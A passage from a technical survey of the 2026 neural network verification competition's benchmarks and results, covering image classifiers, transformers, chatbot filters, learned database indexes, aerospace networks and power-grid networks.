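| | cGAN | generated road images | 2023 | 21 |
| Controllers | ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 2020 | 186 |
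| | LSNC-ReLU | stability of a drone | 2024, as LSNC | 80 |
| | LinearizeNN | aircraft taxiing | 2024 | 60 |
| | cersyve | safety certificates for controllers | 2025 | 12 |
| Verifier tests | Relusplitter | older instances made harder | 2025 | 120 |
| | SAT ReLU | logic puzzles written as networks | 2025 | 100 |
| | SoundnessBench | hidden counterexamples | 2025 | 60 |

The instance counts come from the report's statistics, which do not always match the proposers' descriptions. For example, the description of cersyve lists nine control tasks with two networks each, but the competition ran 12 instances on 12 networks.

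How much robustness dominates depends on the unit of counting:

| Class | Benchmarks | Instances | Share of instances | Sum of time limits (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 12 | 2,377 | 70% | 64 |
| Output bounds and constraints | 5 | 378 | 11% | 35 |
| Controllers | 4 | 338 | 10% | 22 |
| Verifier tests | 3 | 280 | 8% | 11 |
| Total | 24 | 3,373 | | 132 |

Robustness accounts for half of the benchmarks but 70% of the instances, mostly because of safeNLP. That benchmark has 1,080 instances, almost a third of the track and more than the other three classes combined, although its networks are among the smallest in the competition. Without it, robustness would account for 57% of the instances. The final ranking weights all benchmarks equally, so robustness's share of the scoring weight is twelve benchmarks out of 24. Totals such as "3,164 instances solved" give safeNLP much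 more weight than the ranking does.

### Borderline cases

Several benchmarks could fit in another category. Collins RUL mixes three kinds of property: robustness around a given sensor reading, monotonicity, and "if-then" rules that require the output to lie in a certain range when the inputs lie in certain ranges. It counts under output bounds because its network returns a number rather than a class. cGAN counts there for the same reason, although its properties also confine the inputs to a small region.

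LinearizeNN is grouped with the controllers because of its use, but its property is a constraint that links outputs to inputs. Sorting only by the form of the property would move its 60 instances from controllers to output bounds. Controllers would then have three benchmarks and 278 instances in total, and output bounds would have six benchmarks and 438 instances.

Relusplitter rewrites instances from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers but keeps each instance's original property. If sorted by property, its 120 instances would therefore be divided between controllers and robustness. TLL Verify Bench might count as a verifier test, because its proposer wanted to compare general verifiers with algorithms made for lattice networks, and its output limits are random numbers.

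Two benchmarks use a broader notion of a region around an input. In safeNLP, the region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings of one sentence. In Dist Shift, the box limits the settings of the network that distorts the digit, and those settings determine the pixels. Both still start from one given item, and the verifier must check whether its classification holds. Ladner and colleagues describe MalBeWare only by its application, "Malware Classification", so counting it as a robustness benchmark is a guess based on that label.

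Under any of these choices, local robustness accounts for most of the instances. Moving cGAN, Collins RUL and all of Relusplitter into that category would raise its share to 76%. Moving MalBeWare out instead would lower it to 66%.

### The extended track in 2026

The extended track adds six benchmarks and 245 instances, bringing the competition's total to 3,618. Two of the benchmarks date from 2023, and both appear to test object detectors. CCTSDB YOLO has 39 instances. The Collins Aerospace benchmark has six instances, each with 1.2 million input values, the largest inputs the reports list. It is probably the benchmark that Brix and colleagues listed in 2023 as Collins YOLO Robustness.

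The other four are new and have 50 instances each: Adaptive Cruise Control Non-Linear, Isomorphic ACAS Xu, Monotonic ACAS Xu and Smart Turn Multimodal. The organisers had not received descriptions of them when they wrote the report. Judging by their names, Isomorphic ACAS Xu seems to compare networks with each other, and Monotonic ACAS Xu seems to check that advice changes in a consistent direction. If so, they would be the first benchmarks to test such properties of a controller.

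### What changed and what stayed

The benchmarks' subjects have changed most. The early editions covered collision-avoidance advice for aircraft and image classification. Later ones added aircraft maintenance, databases, electricity grids, chatbots and malware. Some of these benchmarks came from outside the verification field, such as ml4acopf, which came from power-systems researchers.

The benchmarks have also come to cover more types of network. In 2022 nearly all of them used fully connected, convolutional or residual networks with ReLU. The 2023 benchmarks included transformers, binarised networks and networks containing sines and cosines.

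Network size has not followed the same trend. Among the networks whose size the reports give, VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, has been the largest since 2022. Proposers often introduced new architectures in reduced form. The vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. The YOLO benchmark replaces the main part of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network. A benchmark's name can therefore suggest a larger system than the one the verifiers examine.

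The properties have become somewhat more varied. Besides proofs that the class stays the same, proposers have asked for proofs of bounded errors, monotonicity, stability and agreement with a linear formula. The YOLO benchmark requires that at least one of many predicted boxes still detects the object.

The form of the properties given to verifiers has barely changed. A property usually consists of an allowed range for each input and a list of comparisons on the outputs, or several alternatives of that kind. When benchmark proposers needed more, they generally built it into the network. The Carvana network counted its correctly labelled pixels, so the property only had to compare that count with 1,314, about 90% of the image. The ml4acopf networks compute how far a prediction violates the power grid's constraints, because VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions. In cersyve, the network contains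 both the controller and a model of the system it controls.

The 2026 edition was the first to include benchmarks available only in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. These are the four new sets in the extended track, which contain 200 of the 3,618 instances. All 24 regular benchmarks are also available in version 1.0, so no property in the main ranking depends on the new format yet.

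## Local robustness of classifiers and detectors

In its basic form, local robustness concerns a classifier N, an input a (such as a photograph), a label c and a radius ε. Write N_j(x) for the score that the network gives class j on input x. The maximum-norm ball around a contains every input in which no single value differs from the corresponding value of a by more than ε:

*B(a, ε) = all x with |x_i − a_i| ≤ ε for every i*

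The property is then:

*For every x in B(a, ε) and every class j other than c, N_c(x) > N_j(x).*

This ball is a box because each input value has its own range, from a_i − ε to a_i + ε. A Euclidean ball would limit the sum of the squared changes, and separate ranges for each value cannot express that limit.

Digital photographs usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and networks often receive these levels scaled to between 0 and 1. A radius of 1/255 allows each value to move up or down by one level. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the ball contains up to 3³⁰⁷², or roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images that can be stored this way, and a proof also covers all the values in between.

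### What a proof leaves open

Each proof covers only the inputs close to one image. To describe a whole network, researchers repeat the query over a test set and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Certified accuracy describes only the test images, so proving robustness for a new image requires another query.

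The proof also covers only the radius it was done for and smaller ones. For example, the two-input classifier used earlier to explain VNN-LIB kept its class at radius 0.1 but not at 0.15. The radius doesn't match what people mean by a small change, either. A person would hardly notice a picture shifting sideways by one pixel, but the shift can turn a dark value at the edge of an object into a bright one, which takes the picture far outside a ball of radius 1/255.

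Finally, the meaning of the robustness property depends on where the label c comes from. If c is the network's own answer on the original image, a proof shows that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. A network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign could still be provably robust on that image, and a network that gives every image the same class is robust everywhere. If c is the true label, the property fails for any misclassified image, because the image itself is a counterexample. The two versions of the property are the same only for images that the network classifies correctly.

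### Results on image classifiers

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,171 of the 2,377 robustness instances in the regular track. The table breaks down its results as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ViT | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
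| Traffic Signs Recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| MalBeWare | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| YOLO | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Dist Shift | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet come closest to the textbook case. They use residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Each instance has a time limit of 100 seconds. The winner solved 80% of CIFAR-100 and 88.5% of TinyImageNet, where the runner-up, Vibecheck from Stony Brook University, solved 89%. The minimal tool SuperSimple found all 33 of the winner's CIFAR-100 counterexamples but proved no instances in either benchmark, partly because the proposers had removed images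 that plain CROWN bounds could prove robust.

These results do not apply to residual networks in general, because the proposers trained these networks using CROWN bounds. Other benchmarks, including ViT, YOLO and safeNLP, also use networks trained to resist attacks.

#### Vision transformers

The ViT benchmark has two small transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, with a perturbation radius of 1/255. Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities together and pass them through exponentials. The network therefore stays nonlinear even after every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, so the argument that branch and bound must eventually finish does not apply.

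The winner proved 123 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck proved 111, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, proved 70. A fourth tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, a suspicious result that a later section examines. No tool reported a counterexample, which is expected because the proposers had discarded every image on which a strong attack succeeded.

The two transformers classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered test images correctly. Even if a verifier proved every property, they would still misclassify about two in five of these images.

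#### Binarised traffic-sign networks

The three traffic-sign networks sort German road signs into 43 classes. Their weights are mostly or entirely binary, which makes them small enough for hardware with little memory or power. Two reach about 96% and 95% accuracy on German test images, and the third, whose parameters are all binary, reaches 82%.

No tool proved any of the 45 instances. The winner found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. The likely cause is the sign function, which these networks use in place of ReLU. It jumps from −1 to +1 at zero and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero there and can't guide an attack. It is also hard to bound, because a neuron whose input might be slightly negative or slightly positive might output either −1 or +1.

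The 36 counterexamples are not fully independent, because a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius. For each network, the proposers chose three images and checked each at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in brightness levels. With five radii for each of the nine pairs of network and image, 36 counterexamples mean that at least eight pairs fail at some radius up to 15. High accuracy on ordinary test images clearly did not protect these networks. It is harder to tell whether any of them is robust at the smallest radius, because nine instances remain undecided.

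#### A very large network

VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values, yet the winner proved all 18 of its instances. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and George Mason University's NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

Part of the explanation is that the input regions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. When only one pixel varies, most neurons in the early layers receive the same values, and many later ones vary too little to switch between active and inactive. The verifier then has few cases to check, even if the network has many weights. The number of neurons that the perturbation could switch is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters.

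The one-pixel properties are also weaker than their name suggests, because each proof covers only the pixels named in its file, which the proposers picked at random. A verifier would have to repeat the query for every pixel in the image to show that no single-pixel change can alter the label.

#### Two benchmarks within reach of simple methods

Most properties in the CORA benchmark are false. The winner found counterexamples for 127 of the 180 instances and proved only 25. SuperSimple came close, with 126 counterexamples and 21 proofs. The benchmark contains nine networks with the same architecture, trained on three image datasets (two of digits and one of photographs) using ordinary training and two methods that aim to make verification easier. The proposers set short time limits, about 30 seconds on average, to encourage fast verification.

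The winner settled all 150 instances of MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark, and SuperSimple settled all but one. If the properties are robustness properties, as the benchmark's label suggests, then no change within 121 of the input regions changes how a file is classified. Malware authors may not be confined to these regions, however, since a program can be rewritten extensively and still do the same thing.

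### Networks trained for provable robustness

Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, also proposed Challenging Certified Training, a new benchmark in 2026. Its six image classifiers were trained with MTL-IBP, a method that uses interval bounds to make the finished network easier to verify. Before choosing the instances, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

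| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

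The first network classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly. The verifier proved that the correct label is stable for 66.0% of the test images and ran out of time on 6.6%. That leaves about 10.9% that the network classifies correctly but that have a counterexample nearby, assuming all the timeouts occurred on correctly classified images. A misclassified image should not time out, because it is its own counterexample.

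Timeouts can change which network looks more robust. At radius 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, 60.3% against 66.0%. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the other 72.6%. These results therefore don't show which network is more robust, and only a stronger verifier could establish that. Kaulen justifies the benchmark similarly, arguing that progress in training has little practical value when nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in reasonable time.

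The networks trained for the larger radius, 8/255, are also less accurate. They classify about 57% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 84% for the networks trained for 2/255. Their robustness properties are stronger but hold for fewer images.

For the competition, Kaulen sorted the images by how long α,β-CROWN had needed and drew ten per network: two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 38 of the 60 instances. It had solved 42 of them under the longer limit, so it must have missed at least four of those in the competition. Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple found all 11 of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but did not prove any properties.

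### When an object still counts as detected

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector predicts many boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. The YOLO benchmark therefore needs a different output condition. Its network divides the image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 845 in all.

In the proposers' rule, the network still detects the object if at least one box predicts the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. Write D_k(x) for the statement that box number k does this on image x. The property is:

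*For every allowed image x: D_1(x) or D_2(x) or … or D_845(x).*

Different boxes may find the object in different images, for example one box in the original and a neighbouring box after a small change. A stricter rule would require the same box to find the object in every allowed image. A single competition query cannot express that rule, because a counterexample to a query is one image with its outputs. Showing that the stricter rule fails can take several images, with a different box failing on each.

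An image violates the property only if every box fails. Detection is therefore easier to satisfy than classification in one respect, because one passing box is enough. However, the query is awkward to write. A box can fail because its confidence is too low or because another class scores higher, so two boxes give four combinations and 845 boxes give 2⁸⁴⁵, about 10²⁵⁴. The competition's format requires a list of alternatives, so a usable file has to consider fewer boxes or fewer ways of failing, or encode part of the rule in extra network layers.

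The rule as described also sets no explicit limit on how far the successful box may move, and it does not forbid the network from reporting additional objects that are not there. A large shift in the box or a false detection would matter to a driver-assistance system.

The winner proved 66 of the 72 instances. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved 64, and no tool found a counterexample. SuperSimple proved only eight, so most of these proofs needed more than simple bounds.

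The extended track has two more benchmarks that appear to involve detectors. The input regions in CCTSDB YOLO have only two effective dimensions, and four tools settled all 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. Four tools also settled all six Collins Aerospace instances, whose inputs have 1.2 million values. All six had counterexamples, so the competition has no proof for inputs of that size.

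### Camera motion and image shear

Two benchmarks start from changes more natural than independent pixel noise. In MetaRoom, a camera in a room moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The proposers project a dense 3D scan of the room into images along this movement and use the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the bounds of the input box. The box has 5,376 dimensions, although the movement has only one, because each pixel can vary separately. If the recorded ranges are complete, a proof covers the whole movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce. The winner proved 93 of the 100 instances and found six counterexamples. Dist Shift avoids this problem by placing a second network in front of the classifier to apply a learned shear to a handwritten digit. The original digit stays fixed, and the box contains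 settings of the shear, so every counterexample is an image that the second network generates. How far a proof applies to real shear depends on how well that network imitates it. Six tools solved all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.

### From sentences to boxes of vectors

The region around an input is harder to interpret for text than for images. A slightly darker photograph is still a photograph, but the points near a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" don't correspond to other sentences.

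The safeNLP benchmark deals with filters that could sit in front of a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose this. The other recognises medical questions, so that the chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe the method behind the benchmark. It works as follows:

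1. Take a sentence that the filter should catch, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate variants of it. Simple programs introduce typing errors and change words, and a language model, Vicuna, rephrases the sentence.
3. Convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called its embedding. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, produces embeddings in which sentences with similar meanings should lie close together.
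4. For each of the 30 positions, find the smallest and largest number among the variants. These 30 ranges form the input box.
5. Check that the classifier gives every vector in the box the positive label, meaning "robot question" or "medical question".

The classifier has only one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The winner and Vibecheck both solved all 1,080 instances. They proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, so 61% of the properties are false.

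#### What a counterexample means here

A counterexample is a vector, and there may be no sentence that produces it, so the 61% figure doesn't necessarily mean that users can fool the filters with 61% of these sentences. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and two variants had the vectors (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7). The smallest box around them also contains (0.1, 0.7), which combines the first number of one with the second number of the other. With 30 numbers, a box has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, the box encloses just seven sentences.

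Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between vectors and language the embedding gap, and point out that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a proved region correspond to valid sentences. Nobody can invert the embedding, so a person cannot read a counterexample to see what was wrong with it.

The gap also affects proofs. A proof does not apply to a phrasing of the question whose vector lies outside the box. The box may also contain the vector of a sentence with a different meaning. In the researchers' example, a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If the vector of the rephrased sentence falls inside the box, a filter can satisfy the property only by misclassifying that sentence, and a proof guarantees that it does.

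#### Measuring the gap

Casadio and colleagues accept that the gap exists and argue that researchers should measure and report it with their results. They introduce a metric called generalisability to accompany verifiability, the share of boxes that a verifier can prove. To compute it, they generate a large set of new variants of the training sentences and count how many have vectors inside at least one box.

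The two measures trade off against each other. The next table compares equal-sided cubes around single sentences with boxes around variants. The comparison uses a classifier without robustness training and ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

| Dataset | Region around each sentence | Regions proved | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | cube, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| | cube, radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
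| | box around word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions | cube, radius 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| | cube, radius 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| | box around reworded variants | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes give excellent verification results, but for the medical questions they contain only ten of 11,209 new variants. The paper describes such results as mathematically sound but "pragmatically useless". A competition table that listed only solved instances would not show how few variants the cubes contain.

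Boxes around variants do better because they extend in the directions the wording varies. For robot questions, the boxes have about the same average volume as the larger cubes but contain more of the new variants. Still, ERAN could verify few of the boxes. Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the verified share to 11.7% for robot questions and 61.6% for medical ones. Training the classifiers against attacks inside the boxes raised it further, to 45.1% and 82.2%.

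#### How far the reply goes

Casadio and colleagues answer the objection that the boxes are mostly empty by comparing volumes. Together, the boxes for robot questions fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³% of the region spanned by the training sentences, yet they contain 47.67% of the new variants. The researchers call this encouraging, and it is good evidence that the boxes are in the right places, because practically none of the variants would fall inside them if the variants were spread evenly through the region.

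The 47.67% figure includes new variants in any box, whether or not a verifier has proved that box, so it can overstate the share that a proof protects. It also stays the same when the researchers retrain the classifier. With 45.1% of the boxes proved, the protected share might be nearer 22%, if proved and unproved boxes contain new variants at similar rates and do not overlap much.

Real questions would probably also fall inside the boxes less often than the new variants do. For robot questions, the researchers built the boxes from six kinds of automatic word-level edit, such as repeating a word or changing the tense, and generated the new variants with the same six kinds plus five that alter single letters. If a person asks the same thing in entirely different words, the question may lie much further away. The medical test set includes rewordings by a language model, and there the boxes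 contain only 28.74% of the variants, hardly more than the larger cubes do.

The reply is about what a proof covers, not how to interpret the 662 counterexamples. A developer could run the classifier on the vectors of the original variants. If it mislabelled any of them, that would be a real failure on a sentence people could read. If it labelled them all correctly, it might still have a dangerous weakness on vectors between them, or it might fail only on vectors that no sentence will ever produce.

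## Output bounds and constraints that link outputs to inputs

When a network predicts a quantity instead of a class, such as the remaining life of a bearing, the property has to specify which values are acceptable. The simplest way is to set a fixed range. Sometimes the acceptable range depends on the input, but people writing VNN-LIB 1.0 files could not rely on every tool to read a condition that mixed inputs and outputs, so they built part of the property into the network.

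Six benchmarks in the 2026 regular track have properties of these kinds. The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The last column counts the tools, including the winner, that solved the same number of instances.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Tools with this total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
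| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Collins RUL | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| cGAN | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN settled 436 of the 438 instances, or 99.5%, compared with 91% of the robustness instances. One likely reason is that some of these networks have very few inputs: two in TLL Verify Bench, four in LinearizeNN and five in cGAN. Verifiers can therefore split the inputs instead of the neurons.

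### Fixed ranges

TLL Verify Bench has the simplest kind of range, a single limit. Its networks have two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and one output, which must stay on one side of a random number r.

James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, built the benchmark from two-level lattice networks, for which fast specialised algorithms exist. Such a network has N linear functions of the input and M subsets of these functions. It finds the smallest value in each subset and returns the largest of these minima:

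*y = max over subsets S of (min over functions i in S of (a_i · x + b_i))*

This structure makes it easier to check whether the output can exceed r. The output exceeds r at an input exactly when every function in at least one subset exceeds r there. Each subset therefore gives one linear program, and the largest networks in the benchmark, with 64 subsets, need at most 64 of them. Checking whether the output can fall below r takes more work, because every subset must then contain a function below r. A general verifier is not given the subsets. Many tools accept only fully connected networks, so Ferlez wrote the minima and maxima as ordinary ReLU layers with mostly zero weights.

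The random numbers have no engineering meaning. Ferlez aimed to have r fall inside the network's output range about half the time, and chose the direction of the inequality at random. A violation always exists when r is inside the range; otherwise, the direction decides whether the property holds or fails everywhere. About three quarters of the properties should therefore be false, but in 2026 the tools found counterexamples to only 12 of the 32 and proved the other 20. The random choices seem to have come out quite differently from the plan.

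Five tools solved all 32 instances, but only four of them produced proofs. The fifth, SobolBox, bases its unsat answers on sampling and optimisation.

### Learned database indexes

An index tells a database where to find the record with a given key. A learned index replaces the usual search tree with a network that takes the key and predicts the record's position. If the prediction is off by at most e positions, the database has to search only a short stretch of storage. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the danger is that the network's output can be arbitrary for keys that are not in the database. Such keys are common; for example, someone who wants all records from 3 March onwards may be searching from a date that no record has.

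Suppose each key kᵢ in a sorted list is at position i. A sensible requirement is that the network assign any key between kᵢ and kᵢ₊₁ a position between i − e and i + 1 + e, where e is the allowed error. Each gap between neighbouring keys then gives an input interval and an output interval. The NN4Sys specifications for learned indexes are collections of such pairs. An input is a counterexample if it lies in any pair's input interval and its output falls outside that pair's output interval, so the file lists the pairs as alternatives.

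These lists can be very long. The benchmark's index was trained on 150,000 keys, and *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) reports 150,000 specification entries as well. The paper also tested α,β-CROWN on three specifications that differ only in their number of entries, all for the same small index, and the average times were 3.1, 6.7 and 72.5 seconds.

NN4Sys has two other kinds of network. One estimates how many rows a database query will return, and the estimate must stay close to the true number. The other chooses the resolution for the next piece of a streamed video, and it must not pick the worst resolution when download conditions are good or the best when they are bad.

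α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances. Its developers had also proposed the benchmark, together with researchers at Northeastern University. Vibecheck proved 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121, and no tool found a counterexample.

These proofs do not carry over to the systems that inspired the benchmark. The original learned index is a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction decides which network runs next. Verifiers handle this switching badly or not at all. In 2021 the proposers joined the two stages with hand-crafted layers, but they have since trained a single larger network instead. Lin and colleagues keep the original networks in a separate "vanilla" version of their collection, and warn that a violation in a retrained network does not necessarily mean that the original is unsafe. A proof for the retrained network likewise does not show that the original is safe. They also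 describe many of their specifications as "better-to-obey" rules that a system could break without disaster, and consider how to design good specifications an open question.

### Why an aerospace company proposed a benchmark

Collins RUL has three convolutional networks that estimate an aircraft part's remaining life from sensor readings at several successive moments. A good estimate lets an airline replace a part when it is worn instead of at fixed intervals. Kirov and Rollini (2024, *Benchmark*) prepared the problem from data on how mechanical bearings degrade.

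Collins Aerospace needs approval from aviation authorities before it can put neural networks into safety-critical products. Among other things, it has to show that a network has no unintended behaviour, but tests cannot cover every combination of sensor readings. The company explored formal proof in ForMuLA, a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that reported in April 2023. According to EASA, formal methods can help assess whether a network is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behaviour, which are among the certification objectives in its guidance. The project used a bearing-life estimator for maintenance on the ground as its practical case, and found that verification tools needed to scale better. A public benchmark encourages tool authors to work on scaling. Collins says its main motive for the benchmark is closer contact between verification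 researchers and the aerospace industry.

The benchmark has three kinds of property. Here f is the network and a is a recorded set of sensor readings:

- *Robustness:* between 2 and 16 of the input values change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate f(x) must stay close to f(a).
- *Local monotonicity:* readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, and the estimate must not move the wrong way. If the shift indicates more wear, for example, f(x) must not exceed f(a).
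- *If-then:* whenever the readings lie in certain ranges, f(x) must lie in an expected range.

All three fit into a query with one network and plain bounds. In the first two, the readings a are fixed, so the proposer can compute f(a) in advance and write it into the file as a number. Because a is fixed, a proof of local monotonicity compares each shifted set of readings with a, but not two shifted sets with each other.

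Seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. An eighth, CORA, also proved 45 but found no counterexamples. The totals do not separate the three kinds of property, so it is unclear whether the 17 failures come from unstable estimates, estimates that move the wrong way, or values outside the expected range, which an engineer would respond to differently.

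### Linear constraints and the skip connection

The network in LinearizeNN steers a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Because the combined behaviour of an aircraft and a neural network is hard to analyse, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, approximate the network with a set of linear formulas. Each formula applies in one region of the input space and has an allowance for error. The approximation is safe to use only if the network stays within that allowance.

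Write f for the network, X for one region, A x + b for its linear formula, and L and U for the lower and upper limits on the error. The property is:

*For every x in X: A x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A x + b + U.*

The permitted range for f(x) moves with x, so fixed bounds on the output cannot express it. Subtracting A x + b from all three parts gives an equivalent statement:

*For every x in X: L ≤ f(x) − A x − b ≤ U.*

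Now the limits are fixed and the middle part is a single number that depends on x. The proposers extend the network so that it computes this number:

1. A skip connection carries the input x past all the layers of f, so that both f(x) and x are available at the end.
2. A final linear layer multiplies f(x) by 1 and x by −A, adds the results and subtracts b.

The extended network computes g(x) = f(x) − A x − b, and the property file only has to bound its output.

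Take f(x) = max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, with the linear formula 0.5x + 0.25 and an error that must stay strictly between −0.3 and 0.3. The extended network computes g(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5x − 0.25, and the forbidden outputs are:

```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y_0 -0.3))
  (and (>= Y_0 0.3))))
```

Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 1 for max(0, x) and −0.25 to 0.75 for the linear formula, so the difference could lie anywhere between −0.75 and 1.25. This does not settle the query. Splitting on the neuron does:

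- If x is at most 0, then g(x) = −0.5x − 0.25, which lies between −0.25 and 0.25.
- If x is at least 0, then g(x) = 0.5x − 0.25, which also lies between −0.25 and 0.25.

The query is unsat, so the property holds. Linear bounds in terms of x can also cancel the part that f(x) and the formula share, as they did in the first worked example.

The proposers attribute the extra layers to the limitations of VNN-LIB. The obstacle was the shared format and how much of it tools could read, but not every verifier was limited in this way outside that format. Marabou, for example, lets users set arbitrary linear conditions through its own programming interface, as Brix and colleagues note in the 2024 report.

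Nine tools solved all 60 instances, reporting that 59 properties hold and that one has a counterexample. SobolBox was again one of the nine, so only eight produced actual proofs. SuperSimple found the counterexample but proved only 14 properties. The counterexample identifies a region where the error allowance is too small, so any safety analysis that relies on the linear formula there has to widen the allowance.

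### Power-flow equations as layers

The AC optimal power flow problem is to decide how much power each generator on an electricity grid should produce, and at what voltages, to meet demand cheaply without overloading anything. Researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the demand at each point of the grid, but a predicted solution may break the physical constraints. The ml4acopf benchmark, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, is about the size of these violations.

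Each of its network files has two parts. The first is the predictor, which uses only matrix multiplications and ReLUs. The second takes the prediction and computes how far it violates a constraint. The constraints are of four types:

- The net power at each point of the grid must equal the sum of the flows in the lines connected to it.
- The flow on each line must stay within the line's limits.
- Each generator must stay within its minimum and maximum output.
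- Each voltage must stay within its limits.

The first type shows why the benchmark needs unusual layers. In the standard model of a simple line, the active power that flows from point i to point j is:

*P_ij = g V_i² − V_i V_j (g cos(θ_i − θ_j) + b sin(θ_i − θ_j))*

V_i and V_j are the voltages at the two ends of the line, θ_i and θ_j are their phase angles, and g and b are constants of the line. To evaluate the constraint, the network must subtract the angles, take the sine and cosine, multiply by the voltages, add up the flows at each point and compare the sum with the net power there. Each operation becomes a layer or part of one. The network then outputs the size of the mismatch, and the property file sets an upper limit on it.

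The difficulty then moves from the file format to the verifier. A tool can enclose a sine curve between two straight lines, much as it does with a ReLU. But as with the vision transformers, the network remains nonlinear even after every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. Tools limited to ReLU networks, such as the University of Kent's Bright, did not take part. α,β-CROWN, which can also split on other nonlinear functions, solved 68 of the 69 instances, with 62 proofs and six counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40.

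The usefulness of these proofs depends on the limit in the file. The proposers started from a pattern of demand with a known valid solution and let the demand vary around it. They chose the amount of variation and the permitted violation by running a simple attack and adjusting both until the attack no longer succeeded easily. These settings test verifiers well, but they don't show that a grid operator could tolerate a violation of that size. The proposers also acknowledge that the variation in demand does not exactly match physical laws.

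The extra layers would be necessary even in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. The only arithmetic operations in Roy and colleagues' grammar are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a specification could express the products directly but not the sines and cosines.

### A second network as the judge

The generator in the cGAN benchmark produces a picture of the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance ahead. A condition such as "the vehicle is 20 metres away" can't be written as a list of inequalities on pixels, so the proposers, a team at Stony Brook University, connected the generator to its discriminator, the network that evaluates pictures during the generator's training. The discriminator returns two numbers for each picture, a score for how real it looks and an estimate of the distance to the vehicle.

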